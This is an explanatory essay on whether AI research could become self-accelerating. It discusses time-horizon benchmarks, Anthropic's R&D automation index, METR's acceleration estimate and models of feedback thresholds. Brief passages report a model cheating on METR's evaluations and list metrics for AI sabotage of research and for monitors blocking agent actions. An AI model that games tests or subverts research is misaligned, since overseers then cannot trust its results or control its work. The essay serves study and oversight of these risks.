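One reply is that today's models learn inefficiently, and that better algorithms would learn more from each example. Reed answers that this doesn't help when there are no examples. He doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine's war effort most.

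Another reply is that an AI system could simulate the practice it needs. But to judge a simulated election campaign, it would have to know what wins elections, which is what it was trying to learn. Reed cites the coding benchmark SWE-bench as a warning, because the software's maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept. If graders make such errors even in coding, they might do much worse in politics or business.

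Some information also does not exist until people act. A company learns what customers will pay for a new product by selling it, and the customers themselves may not know beforehand. Reed links this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek. An answer that depends on preferences and knowledge nobody has yet revealed cannot come from a simulation, however intelligent its designer.

#### How far the argument reaches

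This argument is most convincing for work whose outcome depends on other people's choices, such as running for office or managing a company. It is less convincing where outcomes are already on record. Hospitals record which patients recovered, and courts publish their judgments, though AI companies might have trouble getting permission to use such data.

The claim that AI systems gain skills one at a time also rests partly on how people currently add them. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI, where one engineer spends about a week correcting a single failure in a model. But Cunningham and colleagues note that AI systems may be able to design such environments themselves. An AI system could then make thousands at once, though it would still need a definition of success for each.

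AI companies also don't have to wait for customers to share their data. Reed suggests they could build their own factories and record the workers with cameras and motion sensors. This would be slower and more expensive than editing software, so it would limit the speed of improvement without stopping it.

### Could a narrow system discover a general way to learn?

People enter unfamiliar jobs without years of practice and learn as they go. An AI system might do the same, so it would not need to be a good lawyer before deployment if it could quickly become one afterwards. Drexler had already distinguished the capacity to learn from competence at particular tasks, and pointed out that a system can have one without the other. If AI systems can learn this way, an AI skilled only at AI research would need to invent only an excellent general learner, instead of developing thousands of separate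 skills.

Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen even if the system were optimizing only for better benchmark scores. It might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep updating the model's weights while people use it. Narrow progress could then quickly turn into broad progress. In their model, s would rise, because each gain in efficiency would suddenly increase broad capability more.

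Reed doubts that a secluded laboratory could tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test them on. But a laboratory already has a fairly varied set. It could try new algorithms on unfamiliar games, invented languages, and old scientific data with the conclusions removed, and keep the one that learned fastest. These problems all give quick, clear feedback, though, so an algorithm chosen this way might still learn slowly where results take years to appear or experts disagree about them.

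A reader of Reed's essay raised a different objection based on "grokking", in which some neural networks, after long training, suddenly begin to solve new problems and not just the ones they have memorised. If general ability appears in this way, we can infer little from a patchy record of skills about what the next model will be able to do. Companies could also supply much of the missing experience by starting with industries where AI is easy to introduce. But nobody knows how much experience a broad jump in ability would take, or whether one would happen.

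#### A loop that closes and still falls short

*4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers*, an essay on the future of language models, describes a "Sleepwalking Singularity" in which RSI succeeds without leading to general AI. In this scenario, language models take over the research that improves language models because that research has clear tests, such as whether training error falls or a benchmark score rises. When an agent gets stuck, the laboratory can discard its work and try again. The models therefore need no real originality to take the present approach to its limit.

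At that limit, a system might have an even chance of completing a task that would take a person a thousand years, yet fail a simple trick question in arithmetic. It might also be unable to produce a new idea. The essay compares this to GPT-4's mix of strengths and weaknesses, which was also unintuitive. People might still use such a system to search the literature, prove theorems and write software, and so find a different route to general AI.

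*4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* gives the more dramatic versions of this outcome a 5% probability. It gives a combined 80% to the disappointing versions and to the possibility that language models never automate their own research. These figures are guesses, and they depend heavily on the author's judgement that language models had never done anything innovative, which a single clear counterexample would overturn. The essay also relies on the models' strange mistakes on simple puzzles. It acknowledges that individual mistakes often disappear in the next generation of models, but it provides no count to show whether such mistakes are becoming rarer overall.

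### Observations that would tell the views apart

The idea of a narrow start would gain support if an AI system that was ordinary outside AI research improved its successors over several rounds, on fixed hardware and without people choosing the questions. If efficiency gains came in a burst and then levelled off until people supplied a new network design, that would instead fit the growth-spurt model. Erdil and Barnett's view would gain support if models became good at running long research projects only as they became good at running other long projects.

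Developers could test whether a model can find new paradigms by training it only on text from before a known breakthrough and giving it the means to run experiments. If it found the breakthrough, or something as good, the chicken-and-egg problem would look much less serious. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a model trained on less text might be weaker overall.

To find out whether the result would be general, researchers would have to separate the effects of better learning algorithms from those of better data. Suppose automated research produced a new learning algorithm, and models trained with it became much better at managing companies or settling disputes, although nobody had collected new data on either. That would suggest that narrow skill can spill over into broad ability. Reed's view would gain support if such improvements appeared only after AI companies had deployed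 their models in those fields or bought records from them. Reed expects benchmark scores to rise in either case, so the evidence would have to come from results such as profits earned or disputes resolved.

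## What do the present measures of progress show?

Evidence from profits or settled disputes is still scarce. Laboratories and outside testers instead measure AI systems' ability at set tasks, their share of research work, and how much they speed up research. They also publish fragmentary data on the feedback from one generation of models to the next.

Each of these four can change without the others. For example, a laboratory may double its pace once and then stay there for years. Only the strength of the feedback shows whether progress would keep speeding up by itself, and it is the hardest to measure.

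### Ability at set tasks

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, it rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. These three values alone imply a doubling about every three months. For AI models in general, Anthropic puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven in earlier years.

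Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each half-hour task would complete ten in a row only about 11% of the time, so a long project still needs a person or another system to catch mistakes.

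METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. In spring 2026, it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. When a model solves almost every task in the collection, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any task in it, and a few odd failures determine the estimate from the fitted curve.

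Cheating makes estimates of long time horizons even less certain. In June 2026, METR gave three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours), depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, an increase that would take about a year and a half if time horizons doubled every four months.

The ECI is less likely to hit a ceiling, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks. The best public score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates that the trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year, so progress at the public frontier has sped up only slightly, if at all.

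Other tests come closer to research. In CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems did this about 20% of the time in 2024 and close to 100% fifteen months later. Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds at its engineers' real requests without needing correction. On the most open-ended requests, the rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. However, another copy of Claude judged the successes, and the rate can also change when engineers ask for different things.

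*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks leave out much of what makes research hard, such as ambiguous objectives and coordination across projects. Rising scores are good evidence that automation is getting closer, but they don't show how far away it is.

### Share of research work

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. The scale comes from Epoch AI, which also listed more than sixty AI research tasks to rate.

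At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says the AI "leads", it does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find the problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached level 5. A person still makes the request at level 4, so the 26% does not mean that Claude chose a quarter of Anthropic's research directions.

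Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other work records, and its own models made the ratings. A model might give AI systems too much credit, and the figure could rise just because staff wrote more about their agents. But these errors would have to grow enormously within six months to explain the whole increase, so the share probably did rise, even if the exact figure is unreliable.

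Even an accurate figure for the share of work done by Claude would not show how much faster the work gets done. If 26% of the work stopped taking any time and the other 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because supervision takes time and some of the work would not otherwise have been done.

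OpenAI claims to have reached a similar stage. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Success by this standard is therefore easier to achieve than in METR's tests, where the agent works alone.

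### Why output exaggerates progress

The most prominent figures measure the amount of code produced. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

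The 80% is also a poor measure of how much human work Claude has replaced. If each engineer's output rose eightfold and people wrote the remaining 20%, an engineer would be writing 1.6 times as much code by hand as in 2024. That is an upper limit, and at least one Anthropic employee reports having written no code for about five months. But even if engineers now write none, most of Claude's code must be additional, since the total is so much larger than what they used to write.

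Some additional code is useful but does little to produce better models. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without AI, so counting it as four years saved on the way to the next model would be wrong.

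Extra code can also pile up waiting for people to review it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which holds that when one part of a process is sped up, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole can get.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate what the eightfold rise implies for researchers' productivity, although some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The discussion of his post includes a simple example. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. Even instant coding could then only double their output. For output to rise eightfold, they must now spend at most a quarter as much time on other work for each piece of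 code.

So something besides typing has changed, but the line count doesn't show what. Claude may have taken over some of the planning and checking, which would be a real gain for research. Or engineers may be trying many more ideas, thinking less about each, and finding good ones about as often as before.

### What researchers report about themselves

Asking people how much AI helps them is an alternative to counting lines of code, but their estimates can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a controlled trial with 16 experienced developers, who listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"), the tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made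 them 20% faster.

Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown result is out of date. Their mistaken beliefs are more relevant today, because almost all later figures are people's own estimates.

Those estimates have risen quickly. METR's survey of technical workers, which reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, appeared in May 2026. The fourfold gain at Anthropic is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, who compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

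In informal Slack polls later in the year, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR, which included the polls in a November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, considered them very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

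METR had also objected to an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 report on the risks from its models. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about those risks because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poorly calibrated when they answer such questions. METR also criticised the report's overall argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

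Even if the twelvefold figure were right, the company's overall speed-up could be modest. Suppose AI makes 45% of the research process 12 times as fast and leaves the other 55%, which includes waiting for experiments, unchanged. The whole process then takes 0.55 + 0.45/12, or about 0.59, of its former time, so it runs about 1.7 times as fast.

### The pace of a whole company

A more direct approach is to plot a company's models on a capability index and check whether scores are rising faster than before. Anthropic's system cards use a doubling of the rate of improvement as a test. In September 2026, the company reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

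The estimates have since moved closer to two. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated it at 1.9.

METR's researchers spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewing its staff. Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, they found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two.

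METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but thinks the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

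#### A jump or a faster trend?

A single unusually good model can be mistaken for a lasting increase in the pace of progress. Suppose scores on an index normally rise ten points a year, and one model adds an extra nine. Growth that year is 19 points, or 1.9 times the old rate, even if it falls back to ten the next year. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit this pattern, with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise the same rate as before.

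The unreleased models make that account harder to defend. METR had results for three of them, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, and their scores continue the steeper trend. Globaia attributes the difference between METR's estimate and the Haiku card's mainly to these newer models. They also help explain why Epoch's public index shows so little change. Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, however, and Hugo Bowne-Anderson's *Epoch AI* notes that scores on it are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

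#### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Staff told METR that research still advances mainly through people working with AI assistance, and that AI systems working entirely on their own contribute little.

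If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI by itself would have raised the pace to about 1.7. On these central figures, AI has not yet doubled Anthropic's pace, so METR's estimate may be compatible with Anthropic's September finding. METR's Ajeya Cotra still thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to establish whether AI has doubled the pace.

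Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up research. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

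The report is the best public evidence of a speed-up so far, because people outside the company analysed the data and did not have to rely on employees' impressions of their own productivity. It covers only one company, and readers have to trust METR's judgement on the main points.

### Fourteen proposed metrics

Companies publish reports like these irregularly, and each chooses what to include. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complains in *When AI Builds AI* that public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. In March 2026, before Anthropic's index and METR's investigation, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics that would make this information more complete. They cover the extent of automation, the rate of progress, and whether people can still oversee the research.

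| Proposed metric | Public evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI performance on AI research tasks | Regular results in system cards and from METR |
| AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Occasional trials |
| How often safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research | Some related tests, mostly outside companies' real systems |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Regular results in system cards |
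| Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given score | Outside estimates, which disagree widely |
| Staff views on productivity | Polls at Anthropic and METR's survey |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | No known series |
| How researchers divide their time | No known series |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Isolated figures |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Partial counts and incident reports |
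| Number and performance of researchers | Outside estimates of total staff |
| Division of computing power among activities | Fragments from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Rough outside estimates |
| Actions AI systems may take without approval | No known series |

The best-covered metrics are mostly those that companies can reveal with little harm to themselves. Strong benchmark results help to sell a model and recruit staff, whereas figures on how much a company lets AI decide, or how it divides its computing power, could reveal its strategy. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect several of the sensitive metrics in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

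Some of the missing metrics would be very informative, such as how researchers divide their time. A shift from writing code and designing experiments toward directing AI systems and reviewing their work would be strong evidence of automation in practice. Software could record this automatically, although employees might object to the monitoring.

Other metrics are easy to misread. A falling number of researchers would suggest automation, but a steady or rising number would not rule it out, because people who do the tasks AI can't yet do may become more valuable, and a company may hire more of them. Likewise, the computation needed to reach a fixed score could fall quickly while the best achievable score stayed the same.

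Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. More AI involvement in important decisions might be harmless if the AI's work is improving, but would be worrying if reviewers are also finding more defects in it.

Anthropic has now disclosed partial data for several metrics. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their actions, but this rate does not measure attempted subversion, because a monitor can block harmless actions and miss harmful ones. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI R&D, and about 12% of the portion used for R&D driven by AI systems. Anthropic has estimated that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This estimate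 is evidence of how well AI can check code, but not of how often AI-generated work is faulty.

Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic has urged other laboratories to publish similar measurements. Companies can be compared only once those laboratories do so, and only if every company rates tasks in the same way.

### Feedback from one generation to the next

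Working 1.9 times as fast is not enough to make a company's acceleration self-sustaining if its outside inputs are growing too. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but the computation was still growing.

The successive estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 describe the same trend, re-estimated over a couple of months as more models became available. The increase means that the newer models scored above the earlier line, not that progress accelerated that much within those months. It does not show that each generation speeds up the next by enough, either. Showing that would require measuring how much research effort rises with each gain in capability.

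In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the required rise is about 15% for each ECI point. In Anthropic's Slack polls, staff reported twice the productivity with the newest internal model that they had reported with Mythos 5. Taken at face value, that doubling meets the threshold if the newer model is less than about five ECI points better (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). But if labour makes up only a third of research effort, doubling it raises total effort by just 26%, and the gap between the models would have to be less than two points. Anthropic's internal scores do not convert into ECI points, so outsiders can't tell whether either condition is met, even if the polls are accurate.

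Several other inputs are missing. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research computing used for internal coding by AI doesn't replace these figures, because the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

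They also suggest experiments in which a laboratory randomly gives some teams more researchers or more computing power and compares the teams' progress. Because this would be expensive, the laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour instead. Asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both would cost even less, but their answers would have the same problems as other self-reports.

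A laboratory could measure the feedback itself by randomly assigning comparable teams to the newest model or the one before it and comparing their progress. Outsiders cannot run this experiment, because the newest models are often unreleased and the research is confidential, but they could perhaps observe it. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to let third-party evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its own employees'. But the commercial and safety reasons that led Anthropic to redact METR's findings would also apply to the experiment's results, which would show competitors how much the newest model helps research.

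## Could measurement show in advance that the process is coming?

If a laboratory ran that experiment and published the result, outsiders would know how much the newest model helps research today. They still would not know whether or when that help will be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

A useful warning requires a measurement, a known danger level and enough time to act. For a flood, a gauge upstream measures the height of the river, engineers know the height at which the town will flood, and the water takes hours to arrive, so people have time to leave. AI researchers now have several ways to measure progress, but they have no tested danger level, and they disagree about how much time there would be to act after a signal.

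### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists have a danger level for outbreaks, which grow if each patient infects more than one other person on average. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences derives a similar threshold for AI research. He measures the capability of the whole system that produces new models, including its people and computers, by how cheaply it can complete a fixed set of research tasks.

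A small improvement has two effects on later research. It makes that research more productive, though only if the AI's contributions pass testing and end up in the successor. It also uses up an idea, so the next improvement is harder to find. Burtsev's reproduction number, R, is the ratio of the two:

R = productivity gain that reaches the successor ÷ productivity loss from rising difficulty

Suppose an improvement could make research 6% more productive, but half the benefit is lost because reviewers can't keep up or changes fail in larger models. The successor then gets a 3% gain. R is 1.5 if the same improvement makes further progress 2% harder, and 0.75 if it makes it 4% harder.

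Suppose one of two identical laboratories finds a slightly better algorithm. Its lead grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. This threshold is closely related to the elasticity condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived, but Burtsev's model also includes the delay before an improvement feeds back into research.

### Why the crossing would be hard to see

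Fast progress does not show that R is above 1. A laboratory that doubles its staff and chips makes discoveries twice as fast, but it also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, so R stays the same in the simplest version of the model. In one of Burtsev's hypothetical scenarios, R never reaches 1, but feedback from AI still shortens the time to general AI from 24 years to about 21.

R can also be above 1 while progress looks ordinary. Let k be the yearly growth rate of a small lead. Burtsev's equation for k depends on R, on the delay before an improvement feeds back, and on how fast research is getting harder, which is the speed of research multiplied by the difficulty each advance adds. If that last quantity is 1 per year and the delay is half a year, the equation becomes

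k + 1 = R × e^(−k/2).

The factor e^(−k/2) is there because the feedback arriving today comes from the lead as it was six months ago. Solving for k gives:

| R | Size after one year of a lead that is now 100 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93 | Halves in about 10 years |
| 1.0 | 100 | Stays the same |
| 1.1 | 107 | Doubles in about 10.7 years |
| 2.0 | 170 | Doubles in about 1.3 years |

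Researchers could notice that R had risen from 0.9 to 1.1 only if they could distinguish a lead that shrinks by 7% in a year from one that grows by 7%. Present measurements are much too coarse for that. For example, METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models faster by a factor of somewhere between 1.3 and 3.

Estimating the gain and the difficulty separately would not solve the problem. If each estimate could be 30% too high or too low, a calculated R of 1.1 could mean a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.0. Burtsev says existing evidence does not determine either quantity, so he chose the values in his scenarios to show different kinds of behaviour.

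The scenarios also show that R may already have passed 1, leaving no crossing to observe. In the two fastest, his formula puts R at 1.5 and 3.75 from his starting point of 2026. In a slower one, R begins at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and drops below 1 again well before general AI arrives. Even that brief, slight rise above 1 contributes to general AI arriving after 13 years instead of 24.

Measuring one company may not be enough either, because laboratories learn from each other through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's, neither could sustain self-amplification alone, but R for the pair is 1.1. An evaluator who measured only the internal effects at each laboratory would wrongly conclude that both were safely below the threshold.

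A shorter development cycle would be worth watching for, because an improvement can't feed back until it reaches a successor, however many chips a laboratory has. If R is 2 and reaching a successor takes half a year, a lead can't double in less than half a year. Halving the delay would halve that minimum. Laboratories could report the delay without revealing how their algorithms work, but it would be meaningful only alongside an estimate of R.

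### Accelerations that stop

Even if researchers detected self-amplification, it might be temporary, because the remaining improvements in a research paradigm get harder to find as the paradigm nears its limit. The self-amplification might also be one of the growth spurts Cunningham and colleagues describe, which end when a part of research that AI can't speed up holds back the rest.

Their two-algorithm example shows how quickly the feedback can weaken. If each algorithm uses half the computation at first, a 1% gain in the one that AI can improve raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. Once AI has made that algorithm ten times as efficient, it uses only one eleventh of the computation still needed, and another 1% gain raises overall efficiency by 0.09%. This link in the feedback loop is now more than five times weaker, so a forecast based on the early measurement would badly overestimate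 later progress.

To tell a spurt from a longer acceleration, laboratories would have to record which parts of their work AI improves and each part's share of the total cost. If AI kept making trained models cheaper to run while progress on new network designs stayed slow, that would point to a spurt. Faster progress on designs as well would be more worrying, because designs are the likely bottleneck.

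A spurt could bring several years' worth of ordinary progress before it ends, so it is not exactly a false alarm. The end of a spurt also doesn't mean that the danger has passed. In Burtsev's model, a scientific breakthrough can raise a paradigm's limit and start another spurt, so AI progress could go through several spurts separated by slower periods.

### Would a weaker form come first?

Yudkowsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano have long disagreed about how much warning people would get. In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement would probably either stall or keep accelerating. In his view, it could stay gradual only if diminishing returns cancelled the feedback almost exactly, which he thought unlikely. A small improvement might therefore be enough to make a system that had gained little from improving itself start to improve explosively.

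Christiano replied in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. The mediocre one would already be useful, so companies would use it and research would speed up. He also made a checkable prediction that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. If he is right, people will have clear economic evidence before the most extreme growth begins.

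The crux is how much AI's ability to improve AI can rise from one generation to the next. In Burtsev's model, nothing jumps when R passes 1 and amplification starts out weak, which supports Christiano on one point. But the weak stage need not last. If R rose from 0.9 to 1.1 and then to 1.3 over successive generations, researchers would have several chances to detect the change. If a single training run raised it from 0.9 to 3, they might see something close to what Yudkowsky expected.

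Events so far fit Christiano's first claim fairly well, since AI already speeds up research at Anthropic while people still do much of the work. They don't show how abrupt the later stages will be. People may also see the weaker form happening and still disagree about what it means. CSET reports that some observers see the use of AI in research as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others see something more mundane.

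Economic output may also fail to show in advance that the process is coming. A laboratory could use its best model for AI research long before other companies adopt it, so the loop might strengthen while output grew at an ordinary rate. Christiano's economic signal would appear in time only if companies adopted weaker systems widely and quickly.

### Experiments that could be run now

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that researchers had already learned most of what they could from theory and historical statistics, and that they would now learn more from experiments. Their own estimates of the return to research did not settle whether it is above 1, the level at which progress would accelerate on fixed hardware. The central estimates were above 1, but the uncertainty extended below it. Correcting for scarce computing power cut the estimates by a factor of about three, which put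 them all below 1.

The data behind these estimates are weak. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that Transformers took from computer vision, and counting only one company's staff and chips leaves out academic research. The economic model was also built for conditions in which research grows by a few per cent a year, and it is being applied far outside them. In its usual form, it puts no limit on how many researchers can work in parallel, so it predicts that a sudden, large increase in AI researchers would bring enormous progress almost immediately, even though experiments take time.

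Ho and Whitfill proposed experiments on three questions:

- **How much progress comes from better data?** Researchers could vary the training data and the algorithms separately. If data explained most past gains, faster research on algorithms alone would be less likely to produce an explosion.
- **How much does computing power limit discovery?** A laboratory could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover.
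- **Do small experiments predict large ones?** Researchers could find improvements in small training runs and test whether they still work in much bigger ones. If they usually do, a shortage of chips would matter less.

The last experiment is the hardest for outsiders to run, because testing an idea at frontier scale takes enough computing power for a frontier training run. Ho and Whitfill did not expect experiments to resolve the whole debate. A critic of the proposal would rather study the obstacles to automating real research, such as how many examples a system needs to learn something new and whether it can keep learning on the job. Such studies would be closer to the work AI has to take over, but they would not show how much progress automating it would bring.

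### Low apples and high apples

There is a more basic objection to running tests now. It builds on the model of research in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares improvements to apples on a tree and an AI agent to a robot. The robot picks low apples quickly and cheaply, including some that people have missed, but it can't reach the high ones. People are slower but can eventually reach every apple.

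Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach, and let H and A be the efforts of people and agents, each scaled by how fast they find apples. Then

share of apples left = h × e^(−H−A) + (1 − h) × e^(−H).

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. The second term covers the high apples and does not contain A, so more agent effort has no effect on them.

Suppose agents can find only 40% of the improvements to an algorithm, but find these five times as fast as people do for the same money. With $2 million, agents alone might then find 25% of all the improvements, compared with 18% for people alone. With $10 million, agents would find nearly 40% and people 63%. Spending another $10 million on the same agents would add only 0.3 percentage points. This is why an agent that does a week's worth of human research can't do two weeks' worth by running twice.

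In this model, each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress and gets further than the last, but progress then slows to the pace of human work. A laboratory that tested one generation would therefore find diminishing returns even if a later generation was going to set off an explosion. The objection is that experiments over the next year or two will mostly measure agents that can't yet do all of AI research, while many models that predict an explosion assume agents that can.

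That is a good reason not to be reassured when an agent levels off. The objection applies less to the experiments Ho and Whitfill proposed, because people can run those without agents. For instance, whether a method discovered in a small model also works in a large one does not depend on who discovered it. Someone who accepts the objection can still favour building the experiments now, so that laboratories have working tests ready when agents improve and researchers may have little time to design them.

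#### When the jumps start to grow

In Cunningham and Shetty's model, a robot picks apples, which represent improvements, and each generation's reach depends on all the improvements found so far. The robot can eventually grow tall enough to sustain progress without further human input. This happens if the apples just above its present reach are dense enough that picking them raises its reach by more than it rose last time.

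They also express the condition in terms of METR's time horizon. Suppose a new generation of agents doubles the horizon from 8 to 16 hours. For explosive growth, the extra improvements these agents find would have to take the next generation beyond 32 hours. A laboratory could look for this by measuring the jump from each generation separately. Jumps of 2%, 3% and 5% would be much more worrying than jumps of 5%, 3% and 2%, even though both series add up to about the same progress.

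The early evidence confirms that the jumps happen, but not that they are growing. AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent, made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster. An agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a small language model over two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy considered the gains real but not groundbreaking. By comparison, in a competition to speed up the training of a small model, NanoGPT, a human contributor cut training time by 21% with one new optimiser, which developers later used to train large commercial models.

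Those examples date from early 2026 or before, and agents have since become stronger. The mathematician Terence Tao expected each big advance in the models to bring a few more mathematical solutions within reach, and *From AGI to ASI* lists a batch of hundreds of AI-written manuscripts, many with formally checked proofs. The apple-picking model predicts that better AI will produce more solutions, but such an increase doesn't show whether the gains in AI research itself are getting large enough to produce the next jump.

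Nobody can count in advance the improvements that will be too hard for AI agents to find, but records of past improvements give a rough idea. METR examined the improvements made to NanoGPT between 2024 and 2026 and found that ideas requiring insight appeared throughout, even among the early gains. If the same is true of frontier research, agents may soon need deeper ideas to keep making progress. A better agent might also find many shallow improvements that people never noticed, which would not appear in a record of human discoveries.

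### The budget at which people overtake agents

METR (2026) compares agents with people by measuring an agent's *expenditure horizon*, the amount of money at which the agent and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent gives better value below that budget, and the person gives better value above it. The budget includes the cost of the AI's computing and experiments, which METR's time horizon does not fully specify. The method also uses the size of each improvement instead of scoring every attempt as a success or a failure.

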